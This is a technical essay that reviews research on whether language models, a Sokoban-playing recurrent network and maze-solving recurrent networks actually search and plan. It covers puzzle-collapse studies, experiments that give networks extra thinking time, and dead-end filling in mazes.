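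Shojaee and colleagues also extracted every candidate solution from Claude's written reasoning. On medium puzzles, wrong candidates tended to come before correct ones. We would expect this order from search in text, but also from plan refinement, because the later candidates may be repaired versions of the earlier ones. On easy puzzles, the model often found the correct solution early and then wrote wrong ones, so it seems to have been poor at detecting that it had solved the puzzle.

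In another experiment, the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle, and the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. For the Tower of Hanoi, this suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the solution, not finding it. The result for Checker Jumping is less clear because the supplied algorithm was a backtracking search, which tries legal moves until some sequence works. The model therefore still had to find the solution, although Shojaee and colleagues describe it as only having to execute prescribed steps.

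### How small errors produce a collapse

A fixed rule solves the Tower of Hanoi with n disks in 2ⁿ − 1 moves, the minimum possible. On every odd-numbered move, the player moves the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction around the three pegs, which depends on whether n is odd or even. On every even-numbered move, the player makes the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk. The player never compares two options, so the puzzle requires no search at any size.

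For a model that knows the rule but sometimes slips, the formula p^d gives these chances of solving the whole puzzle.

| Accuracy per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255) | 10 disks (1,023) | 12 disks (4,095) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% | about 0 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% | 2% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% | 66% |

At 99.9%, the model goes from solving most 8-disk puzzles to solving almost no 12-disk ones, and nothing about its method has changed. The drop looks sudden because the horizontal axis of the usual graph counts disks. One more disk means doubling the moves and adding one, so if Pₙ is the chance of solving n disks and p the accuracy per move,

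Pₙ₊₁ = p × Pₙ².

Squaring barely changes a number near 1 but makes a smaller fraction much smaller. If the graph plotted counts of moves instead, the same data would show a smooth decline.

This model fits one of the published results well. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of 8-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine disks. A success rate of 18.2% over 255 moves implies an accuracy of 99.33% per move, which predicts 3% success with nine disks. At that rate, the chance that 25 attempts would all fail is more than 40%.

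A constant error rate per move does not explain all the results. Shojaee and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12. If the rate were constant, the number of disks would not affect how soon the first error comes. Something about larger puzzles must have made each move less reliable. Perhaps it was the taller stacks, or a tendency to skip the working when the answer will be very long, neither of which would be a failure to look ahead.

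Mistakes also matter less if the model can repair them. Dziri and colleagues proved a bound for a calculation that repeats one step many times. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, and a later step happens to put a wrong result right with probability at most c, then the success rate on very long problems can't stay above

c / (c + ε).

If a model has a 0.1% chance of making an error at each move and can't recover, its long-run probability of being on a correct path is zero. If it also has a 0.1% chance of recovering at each move after an error, that probability is 50%. The simulator in the Apple study allowed no recovery from an illegal move.

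### The replies, and the answers to them

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, made three main objections.

The first was that the models ran out of tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes some 41,000 tokens and one for 13 takes some 82,000, so the 64,000-token limit makes 13 disks impossible. The comment's first version had put the limit at six or seven disks because it assumed that models write out the full list of moves again at every step. Lawsen corrected this after readers pointed out that they don't. Most models collapsed before nine disks, so the corrected limit can't explain the collapse. Lawsen argued instead that the models cut their answers short before reaching the limit, and cited one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

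Shojaee and colleagues answered that the models make mistakes long before they reach the token limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. They also dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised version of their paper. Their answer is convincing as far as the hard limit goes, and two replications support it. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a retest with up to eight disks in which no answer hit the token limit. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks.

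In a further experiment by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, two copies of the model took turns, and they began to struggle with only four disks. Most failed attempts contained no illegal moves. The two copies moved disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal. This looks more like a planning error than an execution error, so slips in carrying out a known plan don't seem to explain every failure on the Tower of Hanoi.

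Lawsen's second objection, that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, was correct. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people, yet the models scored zero for failing to do it. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases and pointed out that most models already failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 trips. The unsolvable puzzles do not account for those failures.

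The third was that a list of moves is the wrong form of answer. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the answers were correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a small number of trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, and compared the request to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand. They have a point, since the Tower of Hanoi program is a standard textbook exercise and a model may have memorized it. But a model that can write the program has the general rule, even if it memorized it, so a collapse in the accuracy of its move lists can't show that it lacks the rule. The programs aren't evidence of search either, because the recursive solution generates each move without exploring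 alternatives.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether randomness caused the collapse. Language models usually pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability. The team ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which means always taking the most probable token, and it still collapsed on every puzzle. This rules out unlucky draws as the main cause, but not execution errors, since the most probable token can also be wrong. On Blocks World, R1 collapsed at four blocks with temperature zero but not until 30 with random choice. The network was the same in both cases, so we can't infer its algorithm just from the puzzle size at which it collapses.

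### Short solutions with many wrong turns

River Crossing is a better place to look for search than the Tower of Hanoi. With three pairs and a boat for two, there are 21 possible groups for the first trip. Only nine are safe, and three of those achieve nothing because they send one actor, who must then row straight back. Halfway through the shortest solution, an actor and an agent have to return together, a move that a player who always tries to get more people across would not make. The six people and the boat can be split between the banks in only 2⁷ = 128 ways, so a systematic search in writing would be feasible.

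Small execution errors can't explain failure at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 trips. A model that knew the solution and made each trip correctly 99% of the time would complete the puzzle in 90% of attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed it, with the first error as early as the fourth trip, though it was almost perfect on the 31 moves of the 5-disk Tower of Hanoi.

Even so, this does not show that the model was unable to look ahead, because misreading the rule, lack of practice and poor search would all produce the same score. The simulator records the first illegal move, and a player can detect an unsafe crossing by checking only the next position. In one example with only two pairs, the model's written reasoning treats a safe position as a violation of the rules. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model may have seen few River Crossing puzzles in training.

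Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable River Crossing puzzles and found that puzzle size predicted difficulty poorly. The model reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which takes about 200 trips. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where it wrote the most and, with five pairs, succeeded least often. The researchers attribute this to the small number of valid solutions in those cases.

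A boat for four also allows a simple strategy in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, repeatedly. Nobody is ever separated from their agent, so every trip is safe, and 100 pairs need 197 trips. This is impossible with a boat for three, because two pairs don't fit. So Gemini did well on a very long puzzle with a fixed rule and badly on much shorter ones without an obvious rule. We would expect this if it was good at following rules and weak at search, and the contrast is more informative than any of the collapse curves. But Gemini reasoned in text before answering, so the result is evidence about written search and is only weak evidence about what happens within a forward pass.

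### Measuring execution on its own

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed planning from the task. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to many five-letter words. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

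The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of mistakes. The model made more mistakes at turn 100 when this history contained more of them. Models trained to reason in text did not show this effect. When earlier errors lead to later ones, accuracy falls faster than the table above predicts, again without any failure of planning.

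They then gave the models many words in a single turn and looked for the longest list each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six words. This part of the experiment does bear on the forward pass, and six is close to the few steps of hidden depth that Xu and colleagues found on star graphs. It isn't a strict limit on depth, though, because a network can add numbers in parallel. With written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. GPT-5's result corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.99% per step. If that accuracy carried over to the Tower of Hanoi, GPT-5 would solve 12 disks about two times out of three.

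*LEAD* (2026) and several other projects have since treated execution as an engineering problem. *LEAD* tests models on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping with the best strategy in the prompt, so they only have to carry it out. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that split the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi into small steps and completed more than a million moves without a mistake. A model would need an error rate of at most about one in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of doing this in one uninterrupted run. This result demonstrates reliability, but a system could achieve it without looking even one move ahead.

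The collapse still occurred in early 2026, though the thresholds from 2025 were for models that have since been replaced. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that two frontier models still failed on very deep logic circuits without tools. Their accuracy per step stayed much steadier when they could write and run code.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle, among them the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and dropped sharply beyond some size, often by more than 50%. The researchers had predicted that accuracy would decline gradually with algorithmic reasoning and collapse abruptly with heuristic pattern matching, so they took the sharp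 drop as evidence of heuristics.

That prediction is doubtful, since a tree search with a limited budget also fails abruptly. It also conflicts with the paper's own account of the Tower of Hanoi, where Utsho and colleagues note that the success rate of a model with a fixed accuracy per step would fall exponentially with the number of moves, "leading to sharp collapse". A model that applied the correct algorithm with occasional slips would therefore produce the abrupt drop that they attribute to heuristics.

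## Extra thinking time in a network that plays Sokoban

Researchers can also give the network more computation while keeping the problem and the network's weights the same. The test is whether the share of levels it solves with k extra steps, s(k), is higher than the share it solves with none, s(0). An increase would suggest search, because a search can use the extra steps to examine more or longer plans, while a heuristic policy has nothing left to compute once it has mapped the situation to a move.

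The DRC suits this test because its memory carries over between steps. Each thinking step runs its nine layers once more on the opening position, so six thinking steps add 54 layers of computation before the first real move.

The test can only detect computation that continues from step to step, so it doesn't work on a feed-forward network. Because such a network has no memory, its s(k) would equal s(0) even if it ran a search within each forward pass.

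### A gain of about five percent

Guez and colleagues measured their gain of about 5% by giving five trained DRC networks up to 10 thinking steps at the start of each level and testing every network on the same 5,000 levels of medium difficulty. They found no such gain for a fully connected LSTM, which also has memory but doesn't lay it out like the board. Seeing the same position repeatedly therefore doesn't help every network with memory. The LSTM is an imperfect control, though, because it played much worse. Even a larger version solved only 74% of ordinary levels, against 99% for the DRC.

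Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) in 2024 and measured a gain of 4.7% from six thinking steps, with a slight drop beyond 16. Without thinking steps, their network solved 76.6% of medium levels. If the 4.7% is in percentage points, the extra time let the network solve about a fifth of the levels it would otherwise have failed.

They also tracked s(8) − s(0) during training. Most of the effect appeared within the first 70 million of two billion training steps. After about 200 million steps, it held steady on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. They speculate that the network was learning when to take extra time on its own, so the forced steps would help less.

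The gain also depends on the architecture. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(1,9), which runs a single layer nine times per move, and a DRC(9,1), which runs nine different layers once. Both do nine layers of calculation per move, but five thinking steps raised success on medium levels by 0.8% for the DRC(1,9) and 5.3% for the DRC(9,1). We might have expected the DRC(1,9) to gain more, because it already repeats one operation and thinking steps repeat it further. Bush and colleagues count both gains as behavioral evidence of planning, which seems too generous for the 0.8%. On 1,000 levels, the number they used to test their main network, that gain would be eight levels.

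### Which levels benefit

If extra time lets the network look further ahead, it should help most on levels with long solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues grouped levels by the number of thinking steps at which the network first solved them, and found that the shortest solution was longer, on average, for levels that took more steps.

This result may have a statistical cause. A level counts as first solved at six steps only if the network failed it with every smaller number tested. Each number of steps leaves the memory in a slightly different state, so each test is partly a fresh attempt. A level the network solves in half of its attempts takes two attempts on average, and one it solves in a quarter takes four. If long levels are simply harder, the network would tend to first solve them at higher step counts even without using the extra time.

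The smaller DRC(1,1) also solved more levels with thinking steps, but the levels it solved with more steps did not have longer solutions. Fresh attempts alone should have produced the same pattern in both networks, which suggests that they are not the whole explanation.

The extra time also changes what the network does. On levels that it solved with six thinking steps but failed without any, the network pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it had no extra time. In one example, it blocked the second box's route while trying to deliver the first. With six thinking steps, it delivered the first box straight away and left room for the others. Foresight would prevent this kind of mistake, but we would expect to find mistakes on these levels anyway, because the network had failed them without extra time.

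More thinking time sometimes makes the network play worse. In another example, the network with thinking steps still solved the level but took a longer route with needless backtracking. On the public collection of levels, two to four thinking steps helped on most sets, but further steps did not. The network needed 128 steps to solve one level, and it solved another with 0 to 16 steps but failed with 32 or more.

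The drop beyond 16 steps is not evidence against search. A search program that keeps the best plan it has found so far can't do worse with more time, but the DRC may not keep its best plan. Or its memory may drift during long runs of identical observations, which are probably rare in training, and that drift would hide a search as easily as any other process.

### The comparison with A*

A* is a standard search algorithm that finds a shortest solution. For each position n that it has reached, it computes

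f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g is the number of moves made so far and h is an estimate of the number still needed. It takes the position with the lowest f, generates every position one move away from it, and repeats this until it reaches a solution. This step is called expanding a position. If h never overestimates, the solution is as short as possible.

For h, Taufeeque and colleagues used the sum of the distances from each box to its nearest target, counted in horizontal and vertical steps and ignoring walls. Suppose A* has reached a position after 12 moves, and the four boxes are 0, 2, 3 and 4 squares from their nearest targets. Then f = 12 + 9 = 21, and A* expands this position before one with f = 23. A* took between a few seconds and 15 minutes to solve a level on one processor.

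If the DRC worked like A*, it should need more thinking steps on levels where A* expands more positions. Taufeeque and colleagues report no correlation between the two in their main text, although the graph's caption mentions a weak one. They took this as one reason to doubt that the DRC searches, but allowed that it might search with a different heuristic.

The missing correlation is weaker evidence against search than it may appear, because A* expands one position at a time, whereas the DRC updates every square of its memory at once. With three choices per move, there are 729 sequences of six moves. A program that handled them one by one would need at least 729 operations, but one that extended them all in parallel would need only six rounds. The parallel program's running time would depend on the length of the solution and hardly at all on the number of positions, which is roughly what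 Taufeeque and colleagues found for the DRC(3,3).

The estimate h also makes some levels harder for A* than they need to be. It ignores walls and can assign two boxes to the same target, so A* may expand many positions on a level that is easy for a process that accounts for walls and gives each box its own target. The comparison is therefore evidence against the network using a search that expands one position at a time, as A* does, but a parallel search could produce the same result.

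### Walking in circles

On some levels, the DRC walks in a loop back to where it started without touching a box. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1 and the loop changes nothing on the board, but Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network learned this behavior, which they call pacing, to get more computation before committing to a course of action. They recorded 13,702 loops on medium levels, and most began within the first five moves.

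Several experiments support their explanation. Six forced thinking steps eliminated about 75% of the loops in the first five moves. For the DRC(1,1), thinking steps eliminated about 60%. When the network was about to walk a loop of N moves, the researchers gave it N thinking steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, the network's next 30 or more moves were the same ones it would have made after the loop.

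The best evidence comes from retraining. The original network had no action for standing still, so Taufeeque and colleagues trained new ones with an idle action that carried a penalty between 0.05 and 0.1, while the penalty for a move stayed at 0.1. The smaller the penalty for idling, the more often the networks idled, but the total time they spent on loops and idling stayed about the same. If the loops had been navigation errors, idling should not have replaced them.

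Pacing is more expensive than the 0.1 per move suggests, because training also discounted future rewards by 3% per step. At the start of a level, the reward of 10 for finishing after 30 moves is worth

10 × 0.97³⁰ = 4.0,

but only 3.3 if six moves of pacing come first. Counting just this reward, pacing has to raise the chance of success by a fifth to be worthwhile, for example from 75% to 90%. The average gain of 4.7% would not be enough. Training should therefore favor pacing only on levels where extra time helps much more than usual. This fits what the researchers found when they read out the network's planned moves, which were less accurate at the start of a loop than at the same point in other levels.

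*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) gives a theoretical account of how such behavior can arise. Training by reward alone can produce "thinking" actions, which change only the agent's internal state, if they improve its eventual choice of a real action. The network must already contain sub-policies that the thinking actions can trigger. These sub-policies could be searches, but the theory does not require them to be.

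Pacing is therefore good evidence that the DRC has often not finished computing when a level starts, and that training rewarded it for waiting. It does not show what the network is computing. It also complicates the original test, because s(0) already reflects any extra time the network gets by pacing. Forced steps partly replace that pacing, so they could produce only a small gain even if extra time helps a lot.

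### Corridors of different lengths

An average gain over thousands of levels doesn't show how much time any particular level should need. Bush and colleagues built levels for which this is easier to predict. Each level has a dead-end corridor with a box and a target at the far end. A second target is on the entrance square, a second box is right next to that square, and the agent starts beside the second box.

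Pushing the near box onto the entrance target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor, so the agent can never reach the far box. The agent has to push the near box out of the way first. The researchers made eight such levels, each with corridor lengths of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, and reflected and rotated them to get 80 levels of each length. They tested a DRC(3,3) they trained themselves, which solved 97.3% of ordinary new levels.

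| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed to solve at least half the levels | Layers run before the first real move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 | 9 |
| 6 squares | 1 | 18 |
| 10 squares | 2 | 27 |
| 14 squares | 3 | 36 |

This link between distance and time is stronger evidence of look-ahead than an average gain from extra thinking time. A rule about the agent's immediate surroundings can't explain it, because the entrance looks the same however long the corridor is. A fixed warm-up period can't explain it either, because the network should then need the same number of steps at every length. Information about the far end must be reaching the decision at the entrance, and it takes longer to arrive from further away. However, the pattern rests on only eight designs, because reflected and rotated copies are not independent tests.

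It is still not specific to search. The corridor has no branches, so a search along it needs time in proportion to its length, and so does a signal that spreads from square to square. Suppose every box sends out such a signal, and the network has learned not to push a box onto a square with walls on both sides if another box's signal has reached that square from the far side. Given enough time, this network would solve corridors of any length, and would need more steps for longer ones, without ever comparing two plans. Bush and colleagues did not test this possibility, which is an inference from the design of their levels.

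The thresholds in the table are compatible with a signal that spreads at any constant speed between about 2.7 and 6 squares per thinking step. The DRC's filters pass information one square per layer, which allows up to nine squares per step. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) watched planned routes grow in a different DRC(3,3) on a 20 × 20 level. The routes extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and from the target within the first four steps, or about two squares per step from each end. This is slower than the corridor results imply, but the two networks were trained differently.

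To make the experiment more informative, researchers could add three dead ends of five squares each while keeping the far box 10 squares from the entrance. A search that explored one passage at a time might have to cover 25 squares, while a spreading signal would still reach the box after 10. If the network needed more thinking steps on the branched levels, that would be evidence for a one-at-a-time search. If it needed the same number, both a parallel search and a spreading signal would remain possible.

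Another gap in the design is that the greedy push is wrong in every corridor level. Thinking steps might simply make the network less likely to push the nearest box, whether or not the push is a mistake. This could account for some of the gains, though it would not explain why longer corridors need more time. Testing the network on levels with a second way into the corridor, where the greedy push does no harm, would show how much this effect contributes.

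### Heuristics that also need time

The test assumes that a heuristic policy completes its computation in one step, which may not be true in a network with memory. For example, a network could use a rule to recognize dead squares, from which a box can never reach a target. A corner without a target is dead, and so is every square along a wall between two dead corners if there is no target on that stretch. To apply this rule, the network has to identify the corners and then pass the result along the wall, which takes several layers. With more time, it would label more of the board correctly and avoid more fatal pushes without representing a plan.

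Thinking steps act as extra layers. A network with more layers can combine more rules and recognize more complicated patterns, so we would expect many kinds of computation to improve with extra steps.

Plan refinement is even harder to exclude, because it also produces better plans when given more time. It usually needs more time for longer routes, and training could teach a network to pace while its plan is still poor. A network that refines its plan could also pass the corridor test by starting with the greedy plan and correcting it once the route from the far end reaches the entrance. None of the results so far distinguishes plan refinement from a search that compares several plans.

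The memory may also need time to settle. It starts each level in the same initial state, which may be unlike its state for most of a level. A few idle steps could bring the network closer to its usual working state, whatever the puzzle. The corridor results show that this can't be the full explanation for those levels, but it could account for part of the average gain. This could be tested by giving the network its thinking steps on a different level and then switching to the real one. Any benefit from settling should remain after the switch, but a plan for the wrong level would be useless or harmful.

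### The selection of medium levels

The choice of levels may exaggerate the effect. Guez and colleagues built the medium set from levels that a DRC(1,1) had failed in ten attempts. They erased that network's memory at every step, so it could not carry any computation over from one move to the next. The same network solved about 95% of ordinary levels.

This procedure may favor levels on which accumulated computation helps. Guez and colleagues don't discuss this, but it follows from their description. Suppose that out of 100 ordinary levels, three require accumulated computation and two are hard for some other reason. If the filter keeps only these five, the share that requires accumulated computation rises from 3% to 60%, and any benefit from thinking time on those levels counts 20 times as much in the average.

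Selecting levels this way can't create the ability to use extra time, and the LSTM gained nothing on the same levels, but it does affect how we should interpret the size of the gain. The filter network failed only about 5% of ordinary levels, so at most about 5% of them would qualify as medium. A gain of 4.7% on medium levels therefore amounts to at most about 0.24% of ordinary levels. The DRC that Taufeeque and colleagues trained already solved 99.3% of ordinary levels without thinking steps, so it couldn't have gained 5% there.

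A fairer measurement would choose levels without reference to any network's failures. The A* solutions give the length of the shortest solution for each level, so researchers could draw equal numbers of levels with short and long solutions from the ordinary set and compare the gain from thinking time at each length.

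## Maze-solving networks that run longer on larger mazes

Some maze-solving networks gain far more from extra computation than the Sokoban network does. One was trained on 9 × 9 mazes with 30 rounds of computation and can solve 99 × 99 mazes when it runs for 3,000 rounds. It passes both the size test and the computation test by a wide margin, and there is good evidence that it does so without comparing routes.

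### One block of layers, repeated

These networks have three parts. An input stage p turns a picture of the maze into a grid of features, a block of layers r updates that grid, and an output stage h reads the answer from it. After m rounds, the output for a maze x is

f(x; m) = h(r^m(p(x))),

where r^m means applying the same block m times. Every round uses the same weights, so a researcher can increase m after training without adding parameters. The layers are convolutional, so the network also accepts mazes of any size. Its answer is a map that marks each square as on or off the route. In *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021), which introduced the task, an answer counts as correct only if every pixel is right.

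In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained such networks on 9 × 9 mazes and tested them on 13 × 13 mazes. Networks trained with 20 rounds solved about half of the larger mazes when run for 20 rounds, and up to about 70% when run for 25. The paper compares this to a person who solves a larger maze by applying "the very same search techniques" for longer.

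The intermediate answers also looked like search. In one example, the map after four rounds showed two routes leading from the same end of the maze. Later rounds strengthened one route and erased the other, and the answer was correct by round seven. But by round nine a few pixels had flipped, and the answer was wrong again.

### Holding on to the answer

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) called this decay "overthinking" in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* and made two changes to prevent it. The first, recall, feeds the original maze into every round, so the network always has access to it.

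The second is a training method. The program runs the network for a random number of rounds n, takes the resulting features as a new starting point, and runs k more rounds. It then adjusts the weights according to the remaining error, but only for their effect in the last k rounds. Because n varies, the network can't rely on knowing which round it is in, and has to learn an operation that improves a partial answer at any stage. The full training objective is

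L = (1 − α) L_full + α L_progressive,

where L_full is the error after a normal run of 30 rounds and L_progressive is the error after n + k rounds, which is never more than 30. For mazes, a weight α of only 0.01 worked best.

With both changes, the networks solved 97% of 59 × 59 mazes on average, compared with 83% with recall alone. Networks without recall failed at this size. The best networks solved 74 of 100 mazes at 201 × 201, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel. Bansal and colleagues also show a solved 801 × 801 maze, which took 20,000 rounds.

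This training rewards the network for improving one partial answer, which is close to the definition of plan refinement, and doesn't specifically favor comparing alternatives.

Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern on a task that involves no search. The network receives a string of 0s and 1s and must report, at each position, whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Each answer follows from the previous answer and the next digit, so there are no options to compare. Networks trained on strings of 32 digits solved more than 97% of strings of 512 digits after about 200 rounds. A network that only keeps a running count can therefore succeed on larger problems when given more computation.

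In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) argued that a network needs path independence to benefit from extra rounds. A path-independent network settles into the same final behavior whatever state it starts from. For example, repeatedly replacing a number x with (x + 1)/2 leads to 1 from any starting point, so more rounds only bring the result closer to 1. Repeatedly adding 1, by contrast, gives a result that depends on the starting point and the number of rounds.

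On 13 × 13 mazes, a path-independent network solved every maze and a path-dependent one solved 87%. The researchers could reduce the path-dependent network's accuracy to zero by choosing bad starting states, but they could not do this to the path-independent network. On the digit task, training that encouraged path independence improved accuracy on longer strings, and training that penalized it reduced accuracy. A gain from extra rounds is therefore evidence of a stable process, which could be a search but could also be a running count.

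Whether a network fails the size test can depend on chance in training. Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024) reported in *Rethinking Deep Thinking* that these networks are often unstable during training, and designed a constrained version guaranteed to converge. In *DART*, Tran, Phung and colleagues (2026) trained networks with recall on 9 × 9 mazes from different random seeds. The networks solved an average of 99.9% of 13 × 13 mazes, but on 31 × 31 mazes one network solved nearly all and another only about 48%. Training the same kind of network with a new method raised the average on 31 × 31 mazes from 74% to 99.9%.

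### Changing more than the size

In all the benchmark mazes, exactly one route connects any two open squares, because the program that generates them builds a spanning tree (Schwarzschild, 2023, *Deep Thinking Systems*). A network therefore never has to find the shortest of several routes. The starting square also always has just one open neighbor.

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) changed both of these properties as well as maze size in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. They tested two already trained networks, which they called DT-Net (from Bansal and colleagues) and PI-Net (from Anil and colleagues).

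The size test used 100 mazes at each of ten sizes from 9 × 9 to 99 × 99. DT-Net solved all 1,000 mazes when run for 3,000 rounds. PI-Net was nearly perfect on the smaller mazes but did worse beyond 59 × 59, and running it for 3,000 rounds instead of 1,000 made no difference. On most mazes, DT-Net ended up alternating between two internal states instead of settling into one. PI-Net always settled but made more mistakes, so settling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer.

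The second change allowed the starting square to have more than one open neighbor. Accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net, and running more rounds did not restore it. The program picked the starts at random, so some still had only one open neighbor. If DT-Net solved those as reliably as before, its accuracy on the others must have been below 72%.

For the third change, Knutson and colleagues removed each inner wall with probability p. Since a route already connected every pair of open squares, each removal created a loop. DT-Net's accuracy dropped rapidly as p rose above zero, and running it past 30 rounds did not change its answers. PI-Net's results were nearly identical. A few missing walls made a network fail on mazes of the size it was trained on, even though it could handle mazes with 121 times that area.

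### Filling dead ends

A simple procedure called dead-end filling would produce both the success on large mazes and the failure on loops. The forum post *understanding mesa optimization using toy models* describes the procedure, which in each round discards every square that has only one remaining neighbor, except the start and the finish.

In the maze below, S is the start, F the finish, # a wall, a dot an open square and x a square that the procedure has closed. Walls surround the maze.

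```
Before         Round 1        Round 2        Round 4
S . . . .      S . . . .      S . . . .      S . . x x
# # . # .      # # . # .      # # . # x      # # . # x
. . . # .      . . . # x      . . . # x      x x . # x
. # . # #      . # . # #      x # . # #      x # . # #
. # . . F      x # . . F      x # . . F      x # . . F
```

Round 1 closes the tips of the two dead ends. The squares behind them become the new tips, which round 2 closes, and so on. After round 4, every remaining square between S and F has two open neighbors, so nothing further changes. The remaining squares form the route, which the procedure found without following, measuring or comparing routes.

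Dead-end filling uses only information about each square's immediate neighbors, so it works on a maze of any size. It needs more rounds when dead ends are longer, as they usually are in larger mazes, much as the Sokoban network needed more thinking steps for longer corridors. Extra rounds do no harm. Dead-end filling therefore passes both the size test and the computation test.

Dead-end filling could also explain why the early networks seemed to compare two routes. A dead-end branch stays open until the filling reaches the junction where the branch begins, so the map shows two routes for several rounds before one disappears.

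Now remove one wall, in the middle row.

```
Before         After filling
S . . . .      S . . . .
# # . # .      # # . # .
. . . . .      x x . . .
. # . # #      x # . # #
. # . . F      x # . . F
```

The dead end on the left closes as before, but the corridor on the right is now part of a loop. Every square in the loop has at least two open neighbors, so none closes. The answer therefore contains both the direct route of 9 squares and a detour of 13. More rounds can't remove the detour, because the procedure has already stopped.

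Any loop defeats the procedure, even one far from the route, because the loop and the corridor leading to it both stay open. A 9 × 9 maze has 16 inner walls whose removal would create a loop, so dead-end filling should solve a share of

(1 − p)^16

of these mazes. That is 85% at p = 0.01, 19% at p = 0.1 and 3% at p = 0.2, a rapid fall like the one in the experiment.

### How well the rule fits the network

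In the AAAI version of their paper, Knutson and colleagues compared DT-Net with a dead-end filling program on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and values of p. The two gave the same output 98.8% of the time, including on mazes where both were wrong. The shared errors are the most informative, because any correct method gives the same answer on a maze without loops, but few methods would leave the same loops in place. PI-Net matched the program much less often, though its answers usually looked similar, with pieces missing.

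The network's outputs during a run support the same conclusion. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a forum post about work from February 2023 at the research organization FAR AI, shows the output after each of 40 rounds on a 33 × 33 maze. The network had the same design as the one from Bansal and colleagues. According to the post, the network first marks clear dead ends as off the route, and the marking then spreads back to the junctions. It continues past a junction only after all branches but one are filled. This evidence comes from one maze interpreted by eye, but it agrees with the larger comparison. The post adds that this work led to the research on what the Sokoban network computes.

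Dead-end filling works however many neighbors the starting square has. If S were the third square of the top row in the first maze above, the rule would close the two squares to its left along with the other dead ends. DT-Net often fails when the start has more than one neighbor, so Knutson and colleagues say only that it has "approximately" learned dead-end filling.

The network may combine a general procedure with a shortcut. In training, the start had only one open square next to it, and that square was always on the route, so the network could have learned to mark any open square next to the start. This would fit three findings by Knutson and colleagues: many mistakes were on the starting square or right beside it, accuracy fell as the number of open squares next to the start increased, and the failure rate was about the same at every maze size. Nobody has tested this explanation, and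 it wouldn't account for the answers that missed large parts of the route.

Bansal and colleagues ran a network on one maze for 50 rounds and then replaced its internal features with those from a different maze. With recall, the network recovered and solved the maze in its input. A program that only closes squares could not do this, because some squares on the correct route would already be closed. The recovery therefore suggests that the network can reopen squares, if it represents closed squares at all.

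In another experiment, they moved the finish two steps closer to the start after the network had solved the maze, and the network corrected its answer within a few rounds. Dead-end filling would do the same, because the end of the old route becomes a short dead end.

### Retraining on mazes with loops

Knutson and colleagues also trained new networks on 9 × 9 mazes with loops. Even at p = 0.01, where only about 15% of training mazes contain a loop, overall test accuracy rose sharply. They suspect that the networks switched to a different kind of procedure that can handle loops.

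But the new networks generalized worse to larger mazes, and the researchers could not match their behavior to any known algorithm. Training on a wider variety of mazes had made the networks more accurate overall but less algorithmic. If the researchers had tested them only on larger mazes without loops, the retraining would have seemed to make them worse.

A network's failure on mazes with loops doesn't show that it isn't searching. *When Intermediate Supervision Doesn't Help* describes recurrent networks that learned to reproduce systematic maze-search strategies step by step. They did so at test time, but their accuracy still collapsed on mazes with different topologies. Better evidence against search in DT-Net is that it returns both routes around a loop, since a process that selects one route may select the wrong one but should not return both.

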